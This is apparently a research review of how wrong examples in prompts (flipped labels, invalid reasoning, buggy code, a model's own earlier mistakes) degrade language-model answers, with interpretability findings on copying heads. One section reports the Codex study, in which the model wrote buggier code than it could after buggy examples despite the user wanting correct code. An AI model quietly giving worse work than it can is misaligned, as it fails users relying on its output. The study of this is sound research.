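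In long prompts, a four-layer transformer strongly resisted wrong answers in the examples, even when about 40% were wrong. Wrong answers easily overwhelmed a two-layer model. He et al. found a likely reason for the difference by studying how the two models solve the problems.

The two-layer model mostly looks for a single example that is a multiple of the new pair. If the new pair is (2, 4), it can double the answer for (1, 2), which correctly gives 28. But if that example's answer is wrongly given as 20 instead of 14, doubling gives 40, which is 11 modulo 29, so the error carries over to the model's answer. The four-layer model can combine many examples, so one wrong answer has much less influence.

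The wrong answers in this test were also spread over many possible values. If 40% of the answers are wrong, split evenly among 28 wrong values, each wrong value appears about 1.4% of the time, compared with 60% for the right one. An ideal reader could still identify the right answer with far more errors. With only two labels, a 40% error rate leaves a much smaller margin, 60% to 40%.

These results suggest that the effect of model size depends on the task. When a model already knows the task, responding more strongly to the examples makes it more vulnerable to bad ones. But a larger model may be better at finding the rule most of the examples share when it has to learn the task from the prompt.

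Training data also matters because it determines the model's expected slip rate. If a reader assumes that labellers never slip, a single wrong label rules out the normal reading. After eight right labels and two wrong ones, lowering the assumed slip rate from 10% to 1% reduces the posterior for the normal reading from about 99% to 64%.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small transformers to fit linear functions of 20 numbers. Models trained with noisy labels did better on very noisy prompts than models trained with clean ones. On clean prompts, training with noisy labels made little difference to the two larger sizes of model but made the smallest noticeably worse.

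The kind of noise also mattered. Models trained on clean labels tolerated bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.45 before they did noticeably worse than with no noise. The limit was about half that for errors that grew with the size of the answer and for occasional jumps to extreme values. Cheng and colleagues suggest that transformers may cope poorly with kinds of noise that are rare in natural data.

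### Where real models depart from ideal inference

In the film review calculation, the likelihood is the product of one factor per label, so the order of the labels can't affect the result. Given a prompt with half ordinary labels and half flipped ones, an ideal reader with the three readings above would conclude that the labels were random, but Kossen and colleagues' models leaned toward the rule that came later.

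For these models, this rules out the simple Bayesian explanation, in which one rule governs the whole prompt. It doesn't rule out versions in which the rule can change. A reader who thinks the labeller may change rules partway through should give more weight to recent labels, and ordinary documents do change topic.

The models' response to long runs of flipped labels is harder to explain. In the worked example, the probability that the labels are flipped is above 99% after 16 wrong labels in a row. An ideal reader should then predict flipped labels as confidently as it would predict ordinary ones after 16 correct examples. The real models' confidence leveled off well below that, even when the prompt explained the flip.

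GPT-4 also seems to have followed the examples too rarely on the addition problems. It gave the ordinary sum 21% of the time after eight examples and 15% after sixteen. Doubt about the rule can hardly explain this. If someone adding two numbers got a result exactly one too high 5% of the time, the chance of eight such results in a row would be about 1 in 26 billion. The prompt required a direct answer, so GPT-4 could not write out the rule and check it, and its strong tendency to add normally may sometimes have overridden the examples.

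One could reconcile the account with each result by choosing different priors, slip rates or readings. For example, a reader who assumes that people who flip labels are also unusually careless would never become very confident in flipped labels. But with that much freedom, the account could fit almost any behavior, much as a suitable planner can make any reward function fit what a person does. The account is most useful for predicting the direction of an effect. On this account, a model should copy errors more readily when they are consistent, numerous and close to something common in its training data. The account is much less reliable for predicting how many wrong examples it takes to change a particular model's answers.

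## How a wrong example reaches the answer inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model to find where a wrong example changes the answer. They have to read and alter the numbers the model computes along the way, so most of this work uses small models with public weights.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, has 28 layers. Each layer adds to the lists using attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, so an example can affect a later answer only through attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

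The logit lens is a way to read an answer from an intermediate layer of the model. It applies the model's final step directly to that layer's output, skipping the layers in between.

Some attention heads specialize in copying. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) give the example of a text that contains "Llama 0" and later repeats "Llama". At the "0", one head records that the previous word was "Llama". When "Llama" appears again, an induction head finds this record and makes "0" more likely as the next token. A head that does this with labels can copy a wrong label as easily as a right one.

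### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues looked for such heads in 2023. They tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples in each prompt. In their main test, a fixed rule made every label wrong. For example, business news might be labeled as science, and science news as world news.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with these permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's preference for the demonstrated wrong label doubled as the number of examples rose to 40.

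They then used the logit lens to measure accuracy layer by layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong labels. At what they call the critical layer, the two accuracies diverged sharply, with accuracy continuing to rise for correct labels but falling for wrong ones. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

If the damage happens in the late layers, removing them should undo some of it. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy after the researchers disabled various parts of the layers beyond the 16th.

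| Part disabled | Permuted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only the attention heads in late layers | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only the feed-forward blocks in late layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late layers raised accuracy by ten points with permuted labels and lowered it by 1.5 points with correct ones. The attention heads account for nearly all of the gain. A 16-point gap between the two conditions remained, perhaps partly because the cut came a few layers after the curves had separated. The gain was much smaller in the other two models compared, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

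To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. They searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new word. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those three labels when the model reaches "beet", and makes the model more likely to answer "sport". They call these false induction heads.

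Disabling the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed on average 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Disabling the same heads closed 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones. Disabling five random heads barely helped with wrong labels and sometimes widened the gap.

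GPT-J can often classify these texts from its prior, which is probably why removing the heads that copy labels does so little harm when the examples are correct. Copying adds little to a prior that already favors the same label, but it does harm when the label contradicts the prior.

### What it means to "know" the answer

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. In their experiments, this means values computed partway through the network favor the right label more often than the final output does. It doesn't mean the model settles on an answer and then hides it. Even with the late layers removed, GPT-J was right less than half the time when the demonstrations had permuted labels.

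The early answer also seems to depend on what the labels mean. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance. GPT-J can connect a hostile review with the word "negative" without any examples, but it needs the examples to connect one with "B".

A middle layer can be more accurate than the final output even when nothing in the prompt is wrong. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the labels were correct. Liu tested the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with eight examples all labelled "cat". The logit lens gave the right answer for nearly every dog description in layers 9 to 11, and for none by layer 14. Accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% to 49%. Liu measured accuracy only on dog descriptions, so a middle layer that gave "dog" for any text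 would also have scored 100%.

The pattern depends somewhat on how researchers measure it. Halawi and colleagues corrected for each model's preference for some labels over others. Without this correction, accuracy in the early layers was sometimes no better than chance. On film reviews with wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell through the layers for 10 of the 15 prompt formats they tried.

Ye and colleagues question whether the late layers are making a mistake. In their view, permuted labels define a two-step task in which the model classifies the text and then swaps the label. They studied the same sum-plus-one rule that Lin and Lee gave GPT-4, but with an ordinary plus sign, as in 1+1=3. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B answered with the sum plus one 86% of the time.

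They traced the extra one through the network:

1. At the equals sign in each example, the early layers produce the ordinary sum.
2. The next token is one higher, and a group of heads records the discrepancy there.
3. At the new question, another group of heads retrieves these records and shifts the answer up by one.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six heads in the last group with what those heads produce after ordinary sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. The same heads also helped Gemma with a letter-shifting cipher and with addition in base 8. Ye and colleagues warn that disabling such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. The heads apply whatever shift the examples contain, whether or not the user intended it.

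### How a label gets copied

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a more detailed account of copying, based on three newer models with three to four billion parameters. The examples in the prompts were short sentences, each paired with an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". In the middle layers, about twenty heads add the class of each example sentence to the numbers that represent its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety later heads find the labels whose stored class matches that sentence's class and copy them.

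Replacing one example sentence with a sentence from the other class, while keeping the original label, makes the label wrong. In Qwen3-4B, with six examples in the prompt, this change lowered the odds of the correct answer relative to the other label by a factor of about 18. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect. The same experiment on a Llama model changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

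Gao and Gao also tried labels that have their own meaning. The copying heads again carried the part of the answer that follows the examples, but the part that follows the meaning of the words came from elsewhere in the network. This fits the idea that a model's prior and its examples compete when labels are flipped. The copying heads played the same role after instruction tuning, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to remove the mechanism that reproduces wrong labels.

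### One bad example among eight

In most of these experiments, either all the labels were wrong or the model could answer without the examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose tasks that a model can do only by using the examples, then corrupted just one example.

In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by 6 ? 3. Three of the examples use addition, so the answer should be 9, but 7 ? 2 = 5 uses subtraction, which would give 3. In the other task, invented words stand for colors and objects. Several examples show that "zandolex" means purple, and one says that it means blue.

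Without examples, four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did little better than guessing. With four correct examples, they scored between 82% and 99%. One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case. The damage persisted with eight examples, seven of them correct.

The models usually followed the corrupted example rather than making unrelated errors. Qwen3-4B used the corrupted operation in 81% of the arithmetic questions that it answered correctly with clean examples but wrongly with a corrupted one, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 71%. Choosing at random between the two wrong operations would have produced the corrupted one about half the time.

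A majority vote would have ignored the bad example, as it does in behavioral cloning. An ideal Bayesian reader would have ignored it too. If a tenth of examples are slips, split evenly between the two wrong operations, seven correct examples and one bad one make the right operation about 34 million times as likely as the one the bad example shows. Jiao and colleagues had their models pick the most likely token at every step, so random sampling can't explain the errors.

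Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations could detect both the correct and the corrupted operation from the early-to-middle layers on. According to the logit lens, the model began to favor particular answers only in the late layers. In one late layer, the probability of the correct operation fell from 0.53 with four clean examples to 0.39 when one of them was corrupted, while that of the corrupted operation rose from zero to 0.22. The corrupted operation thus had more than a third of their combined probability, although it appeared in only a quarter of the examples.

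Halawi and colleagues had found almost no effect of wrong labels in the early layers. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and tools. GPT-J could classify many texts without using the examples, whereas only the examples show what the question mark means. A classifier can also detect information that the model hasn't yet used to produce an answer.

Jiao and colleagues identified two types of attention head that help the bad example win:

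- **Vulnerability heads**, mostly in the early-to-middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the example there is corrupted.
- **Susceptible heads**, mostly in the late layers, shift their support from the right answer toward the corrupted one when a single bad example appears.

The vulnerability heads help explain why some examples influence the answer more than others. The same corruption did more damage in some positions than in others, and disabling these heads made the damage more even across positions. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads.

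Disabling five to ten heads of either type usually improved accuracy on corrupted prompts, while disabling random heads lowered it. The gains were modest, at most 11% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 60% to about 67%. In Qwen3-4B the gain was always below 2%, even though its errors followed the corrupted rule most often. These heads evidently explain only a small part of the effect in that model.

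### Larger models and longer answers

A minority of wrong examples can also reduce larger models' accuracy, though less predictably. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models from 2024, ten examples of a hidden rule and asked them to write the rule as a short program. The prompt warned that some examples might be wrong. With one wrong example in ten, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on a letter-shifting cipher fell from 50% to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose from 68% to 75%. On rules for rearranging lists of numbers, both models lost only two or three percentage points.

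Small changes in average accuracy can hide larger changes on individual problems. In one case, overall accuracy stayed the same even though the model's result changed on 30% of the problems, because new failures and new successes canceled out. The wrong examples in the cipher and list tasks contained random substitutions, so they offered no alternative rule to copy. Results from these tasks show that a minority of errors can disrupt a large model, but not that the model reproduces them.

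Li and colleagues had more success when they made the vote explicit. In their method, the model proposes several rules, a program runs each one on the examples, and the model revises the one that fits best. Noise lowered this method's accuracy by 2.1% on average, compared with 3.6% to 8.5% for other ways of prompting.

The evidence about what happens inside the network comes from models with at most 20 billion parameters, and the answers were nearly always a single label, word or number. A large reasoning model could check the examples and notice one that doesn't fit. Jiao and colleagues did ask their small models to think step by step, and one bad example still misled them. However, the researchers cut off each response at 2,048 tokens, and if it contained no marked answer, their scoring program took another number from the text. Some of the errors may therefore come from responses cut off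 while the model was still working through the conflict.

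## Faulty reasoning and buggy code as examples

A label is a single word, so a model either copies it or doesn't. A worked solution or a piece of code has many parts, including its layout, the facts it uses, the order of its steps, its logic and its result. A model could copy some of these and ignore the others.

### Bad logic with the right answer

The examples in chain-of-thought prompts contain worked solutions, which encourage the model to write out its own steps before it answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, replaced the reasoning in these examples with nonsense but kept the correct final answers.

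One example problem is to find how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution calculates that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

All eight examples in the prompt were like this. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for two OpenAI models as well as Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM.

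| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Valid reasoning in the wrong order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

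Examples with valid reasoning raised text-davinci-002's score by 33 points, and examples with invalid reasoning still raised it by 24. For text-davinci-003, the gains were 39 and 36 points.

The models didn't copy the invalid reasoning in the examples. When text-davinci-002 got the right answer, its steps were nearly always valid. It also made the same kinds of mistakes as it did with valid examples, such as leaving out a step. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to solve such problems in pre-training. On this view, the examples mainly showed them that an answer should look like an ordered series of steps about the question.

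The comparison probably overstates what the model learned from the invalid examples. Examples with bare answers lead a model to answer immediately, while any worked example, however bad, leads it to write out some steps first. Writing out steps may account for part of the 24-point gain.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues repeated the experiment with Codex on 23 harder tasks. One of their invalid examples evaluates the expression "not ((not not True))". It replaces "not not True" with "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, drops another "not" in the same way, and reaches the correct answer, False.

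On average, examples with invalid reasoning worked nearly as well as examples with valid reasoning and better than examples with answers alone, though the results varied a lot between tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published examples for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. One example gave −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183.

Other changes to the examples lowered performance far more. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, putting the steps in the wrong order removed more than half of the gain from worked solutions in every model except Flan-PaLM. Replacing the solution with one about a different problem removed nearly all of it. For example, the question about chocolates might come with a calculation about the length of someone's hair.

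In that case the models did copy their examples. Wang and colleagues read 20 of text-davinci-002's solutions and found that 15 were about something other than the question, such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. The examples in the prompt also ended in wrong answers, which may have added to the harm. But examples with steps in the wrong order did harm even though their answers were right.

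A model can copy a change of subject but not bad logic when only the change of subject is consistent across the examples. The eight invalid solutions were each wrong in a different way, so they contained no faulty method to learn. Solutions that always reason about some other problem share a pattern that a model can learn.

### Newer tests of faulty reasoning

Later experiments show that faulty reasoning in examples can do harm if there is enough of it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested open models from 2024 with up to 40 faulty examples. Some examples had sound reasoning and a wrong final answer, and others had wrong reasoning and the right answer. Four or five examples of either kind made little difference, but 40 cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

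A third task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. Wrong reasoning in the examples hardly mattered, but wrong answers hurt performance more than in any other task. The researchers had swapped "yes" and "no" in every example, so the models learned the simple rule of reversing their answers.

On GSM8K the wrong answers were random numbers, so the models had no particular mistake to copy, and the fall in accuracy suggests that they became less reliable. The faulty reasoning did follow a rule, because it swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, but accuracy alone can't show whether the models copied those swaps.

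Wrong steps may also matter more when the task is unfamiliar. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that inaccurate steps in the examples lowered accuracy by 2.2% to 40.4%, compared with 1.4% to 19.8% for irrelevant ones. One of its tasks is base-9 arithmetic, where "5 + 9 = 14" is an example of an inaccurate step. Models have presumably seen few base-9 sums, so they rely more on the examples, and this error steers them back to the base-10 arithmetic they already know.

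The irrelevant steps may have done less harm than the solutions about other problems because they were added to reasoning that was otherwise sound. Qiu and colleagues also found that irrelevant facts and shuffled premises in the examples made almost no difference on easy logic puzzles. Qwen3.5 2B, a recent model, scored 79.8% with all eight examples altered, 78.6% with none altered, and 63.7% without examples.

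Examples from a different task can even help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, worked examples about sports or coin flips led models to reason step by step about math problems, sometimes almost as successfully as math examples did. The reasoning in each of these examples fitted its question, unlike the reasoning in the chocolates-and-hair example, from which text-davinci-002 evidently learned that its own reasoning didn't have to fit the question.

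Stronger models may make little use of worked examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that the larger Qwen2.5 models usually did at least as well on math problems without examples. Some of the examples' apparent benefit came from a common scoring program that took the last number in the response as the answer. The examples led models to put the answer there.

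Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" had little effect on the performance of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, although older models such as Llama 2 7B still benefited from intact examples. However, a string of X's gives a model nothing to copy, so a model that ignores garbled examples might still follow a clear and consistent mistake.

Reasoning models sometimes copy steps from one problem to another where they don't belong, according to *From Harm to Help*. In its illustration, a model has to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. A worked example for a different problem splits the same digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

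The conclusion is correct, although the paper treats it as a mistake. The digits add up to 36, which is even, so the difference between the two sums must be even. It must also be a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, which is impossible because four different digits add up to at least 10. If the model copied the figure without proving it, this is another case of faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

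A model trained on long, faulty solutions also doesn't simply inherit all of their mistakes. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that when 4,618 correct solutions were altered and used for training, deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content of individual steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that even solutions with wrong final answers can be useful training data, because many of their steps are still correct.

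There is less evidence on leading models. Nam and colleagues showed that mistakes in a conversation can mislead GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their conversations contained wrong answers, not worked examples that all had the same flaw.

### Codex and buggy examples

When OpenAI introduced Codex in 2021, its researchers tested whether bugs in the prompt lead to more bugs in the output. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 standard programming problems. Each prompt contained three problems with solutions, either all correct or all buggy, followed by a new problem for Codex to solve.

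In one problem, a function has to list the planets between two given planets. The buggy solution works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it handles only pairs in which the first planet is nearer the Sun.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for bigger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers called this misalignment, as opposed to incompetence, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

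1. Codex is able to write better code, because it does so after correct examples.
2. It is able to tell when the user wants correct code. The researchers didn't test this directly, but assumed that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction.
3. The user does want correct code.
4. Codex still writes worse code when the examples contain bugs.

They attribute this to the training objective. Codex learned to continue code as its training data would, and buggy code is often followed by more buggy code.

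The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Codex can tell what the user wants. The researchers count a model as already able to do anything it could learn from a little extra training. That standard is easy to meet, and meeting it is little evidence that Codex recognized what the user wanted while it was writing the code.

They also considered a rival explanation, that buggy code was unfamiliar and confused the model, so Codex might not have been capable of writing good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely because Codex had learned from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code. They had also chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that compiled and often ran without errors.

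This answer is plausible but indirect. Including correct examples that were just as unusual would have been a better check. If those had also made the code worse, unfamiliarity would have been the more likely explanation.

Even if the researchers were right, Codex may have been matching the general quality of the code rather than reproducing particular bugs. The mistake about the order of the planets has no obvious counterpart in a function that looks for vowels. Similarly, a base model given a careless author's forum post would go on making careless mistakes. Matching quality would also explain the larger gap for bigger models, if they are better at recognizing what sort of programmer they are imitating.

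The researchers suggested training on human feedback as one possible remedy. Developers now use a lot of post-training, so the 2021 result is weak evidence about how current coding models respond to buggy examples.

### Completing code that contains a bug

In a code editor, the bug is often in the unfinished program itself. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took the first part of a correct function, reversed one operator and asked models to complete the rest. One function checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. After the change, it subtracts deposits instead of adding them.

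The model CodeGen 2B passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it started from the original code, but only 3.1% of the time from the altered code. The pass rate rose to 9.3% when the researchers removed the partial code and left only the problem description and the start of the function.

In about 90% of the cases with failures, the model's usual completions were the same as for the correct code. Those completions were bound to fail, because the researchers had kept only the bugs that broke the original program. So although these failures look like copying, they happened because the model responded too little to the error.

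Models sometimes worked around the bug. In one case, where the researchers had changed "not equal" to "equal", the model restructured the rest of the function and got the right result. When another model rewrote the most suspicious line before CodeGen 2B completed the code, CodeGen 2B's score rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. The same step lowered its score from 54.9% to 49.6% on code with no bug. Today's coding agents can edit earlier lines, so they are better placed to deal with such bugs than a model that can only add code after them.

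In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) found errors that couldn't have come from the prompt. They collected 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects, cut off the code just before each faulty line, and had seven models write the next line. On average, each model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. About 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original programmer's mistake, rising to 83% for GPT-4o.

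The projects are public, so the models may have learned the faulty versions in training, which would make these errors inherited through behavioral cloning. Some lines may also be easy for anyone to get wrong in the same way. In one example, both GPT-3.5 and the original programmer wrote "p1" where the code needed "p2". A model that repeats a bug from its prompt might therefore have made the same mistake if the prompt had not contained it.

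### Free-form answers

Wrong examples also do more harm when the model writes an answer than when it picks one from a short list. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on six tasks, including answering questions and writing code. Some of the wrong answers in the examples were irrelevant to the question, and others were plausible.

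For example, one prompt includes a question about the smallest unit of an organ, with the answer "Earth" instead of "cells". The model then answers "Earth" when asked for the smallest units of all living organisms. If the example answer is "tissues", the model answers "tissues".

On a set of science questions, 68% of the model's answers exactly matched the correct answer when the examples were right. This fell to 28% when 60% of the example answers were unrelated to their questions, and to 50% when the same share were plausible but wrong. Adding more examples with the same share of errors didn't help and often lowered accuracy.

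This may be partly because even a wrong label shows the model what kind of answer to give, which "Earth" doesn't. A longer answer can also go wrong at any word.

Choosing examples that resemble the new question makes their errors more harmful, because the model follows similar examples more closely. On a task that turns geography questions into database queries, similar examples gave a score of 44% and random ones 28% when all the answers were correct. When 60% of the answers were unrelated, similar examples gave 10% and random ones 14%. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in classification, where wrong labels did little harm in random examples but considerable harm in similar ones.

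Training on the task offers some protection against faulty examples. Raith (2025), in *Towards a Better Understanding of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 with Tower, which was trained for translation. Examples that paired a sentence with the wrong translation hurt Llama more than Tower, especially in languages Tower had been trained on. Moderate grammatical errors had little effect on either model, but errors in the translation did more harm than errors in the original sentence.

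### When faulty examples do harm

Many faulty examples do no harm because the model can already do the task and needs the examples less. Flan-PaLM had trained on worked solutions to similar problems, and its accuracy was about the same whether those in its prompt were valid, invalid, out of order or about a different problem. But knowing the task helps less when the error is in text the model has to build on. CodeGen 2B failed some problems when it had to continue from a bug, even though it could solve them from the description alone.

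The pattern of the errors affects the kind of harm they do. Random wrong answers made models less accurate on GSM8K, while consistently reversed ones taught them to give the wrong answer about the coin. Eight invalid solutions that had only their format and correct answers in common did much less damage.

The early experiments on invalid reasoning were therefore a fairly mild test. They used only a few examples of familiar kinds of problems, with no repeated mistake and no wrong final answers. A harder test might use 40 tax calculations that all deduct the same allowance twice and arrive at the wrong amount. The coin-flip results suggest that a model might well learn to repeat this error, especially if its training had covered little about tax.

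## When the errors in the prompt are the model's own

In a long task, a language model's prompt includes its own earlier output. By the 51st question, the prompt contains 50 worked examples in which the model itself was the demonstrator, including any mistakes it made.

This resembles compounding error in behavioral cloning, because one mistake makes the next more likely. A cloned driving policy fails when the kart drifts off course because its training never covered that position. A language model can fail for the same reason, but its earlier mistakes may also serve as evidence that the text has a careless author. A base model should continue a careless author's forum post with more mistakes, and it may do the same when the earlier mistakes are its own.

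Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the author of the work it is continuing being careful, with 1% of steps wrong, and a 10% probability to the author being careless, with 20% wrong. If the model's error rate matches the author's expected error rate, then by Bayes' rule its error rate on the 11th step is 1.2% after ten correct steps, 5.7% if one of the ten was wrong, and 18% if two were. A clone that sees only the current situation can't use earlier errors to infer how careful the author is.

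### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The model has to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

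They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest nearly always got the first total right. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when these were separate tasks, so they seem to struggle with doing both while keeping track of the total.

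Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just one early mistake carried forward. The decline could come from the prompt getting longer or from the mistakes in it.

The researchers separated the effect of length from the effect of errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are right, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of errors rises, the errors are responsible, because the length stays the same.

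Both effects appeared. Length affected larger models less, and three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same origin as in-context learning, since in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, and larger models are better at that. Larger models also follow flipped labels more than smaller ones do, which fits this explanation.

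The experiment shows that earlier mistakes cause later ones, but not how. The later mistakes would occur if the model inferred that the author was careless, and they might also occur if incorrect totals in the history confused it.

Self-conditioning also affects longer written answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing how much of a model's earlier text was correct strongly affected the accuracy of what the model wrote next, and that length had a separate effect.

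Nam and colleagues found clearer evidence of copying by asking the same question repeatedly, with the same wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply. When Gemma 2 2B then answered hard science questions incorrectly, it chose the inserted option 45% of the time after two such replies and 94% after five, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Five wrong replies also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial reasoning.

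### How mistakes shorten a task

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p^H. Setting this equal to one half gives the horizon length:

H = log(1/2)/log(p)

For p = 0.99, this is 0.6931/0.01005, or about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 it is about 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks, which is the main argument of Sinha and colleagues.

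Self-conditioning can't shorten this horizon, because the first mistake counts as failure and the history contains no errors before it. It matters in tasks where a model can make a few mistakes and still succeed, such as programming with tests that catch some of them. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each mistake. The table shows how many steps it takes for the chance of success to fall below one half.

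| Mistakes the task can survive | Error rate stays at 1% | Error rate rises after each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 168 | 123 |
| 2 | 268 | 158 |

Over 200 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 2 with a constant rate and 6.3 with a rising one.

### Models that reason first

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition on the running total. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

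- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task, which may weaken its tendency to write whatever is most likely to come next.
- The prompt leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh.

The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably they could recompute the total from the words, which were all still in the prompt. An agent that has deleted the wrong file can't ignore its mistake as easily.

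A further test doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step. But they lacked the training that makes Qwen3 think in every turn, and the researchers had to keep earlier reasoning in the prompt because the models stopped reasoning without it. The researchers also generated the faulty reasoning with a program, so it may not have resembled the models' own.

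Reasoning offers less protection when the prompt contains a complete but wrong solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On 132 difficult science questions, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 57.6% to 34.2% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 47.0% to 16.9%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested only on competition mathematics, where their accuracy never fell by more than about 6 points.

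Telling the models the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. This suggests the models reused parts of the draft's reasoning, even after rejecting its answer.
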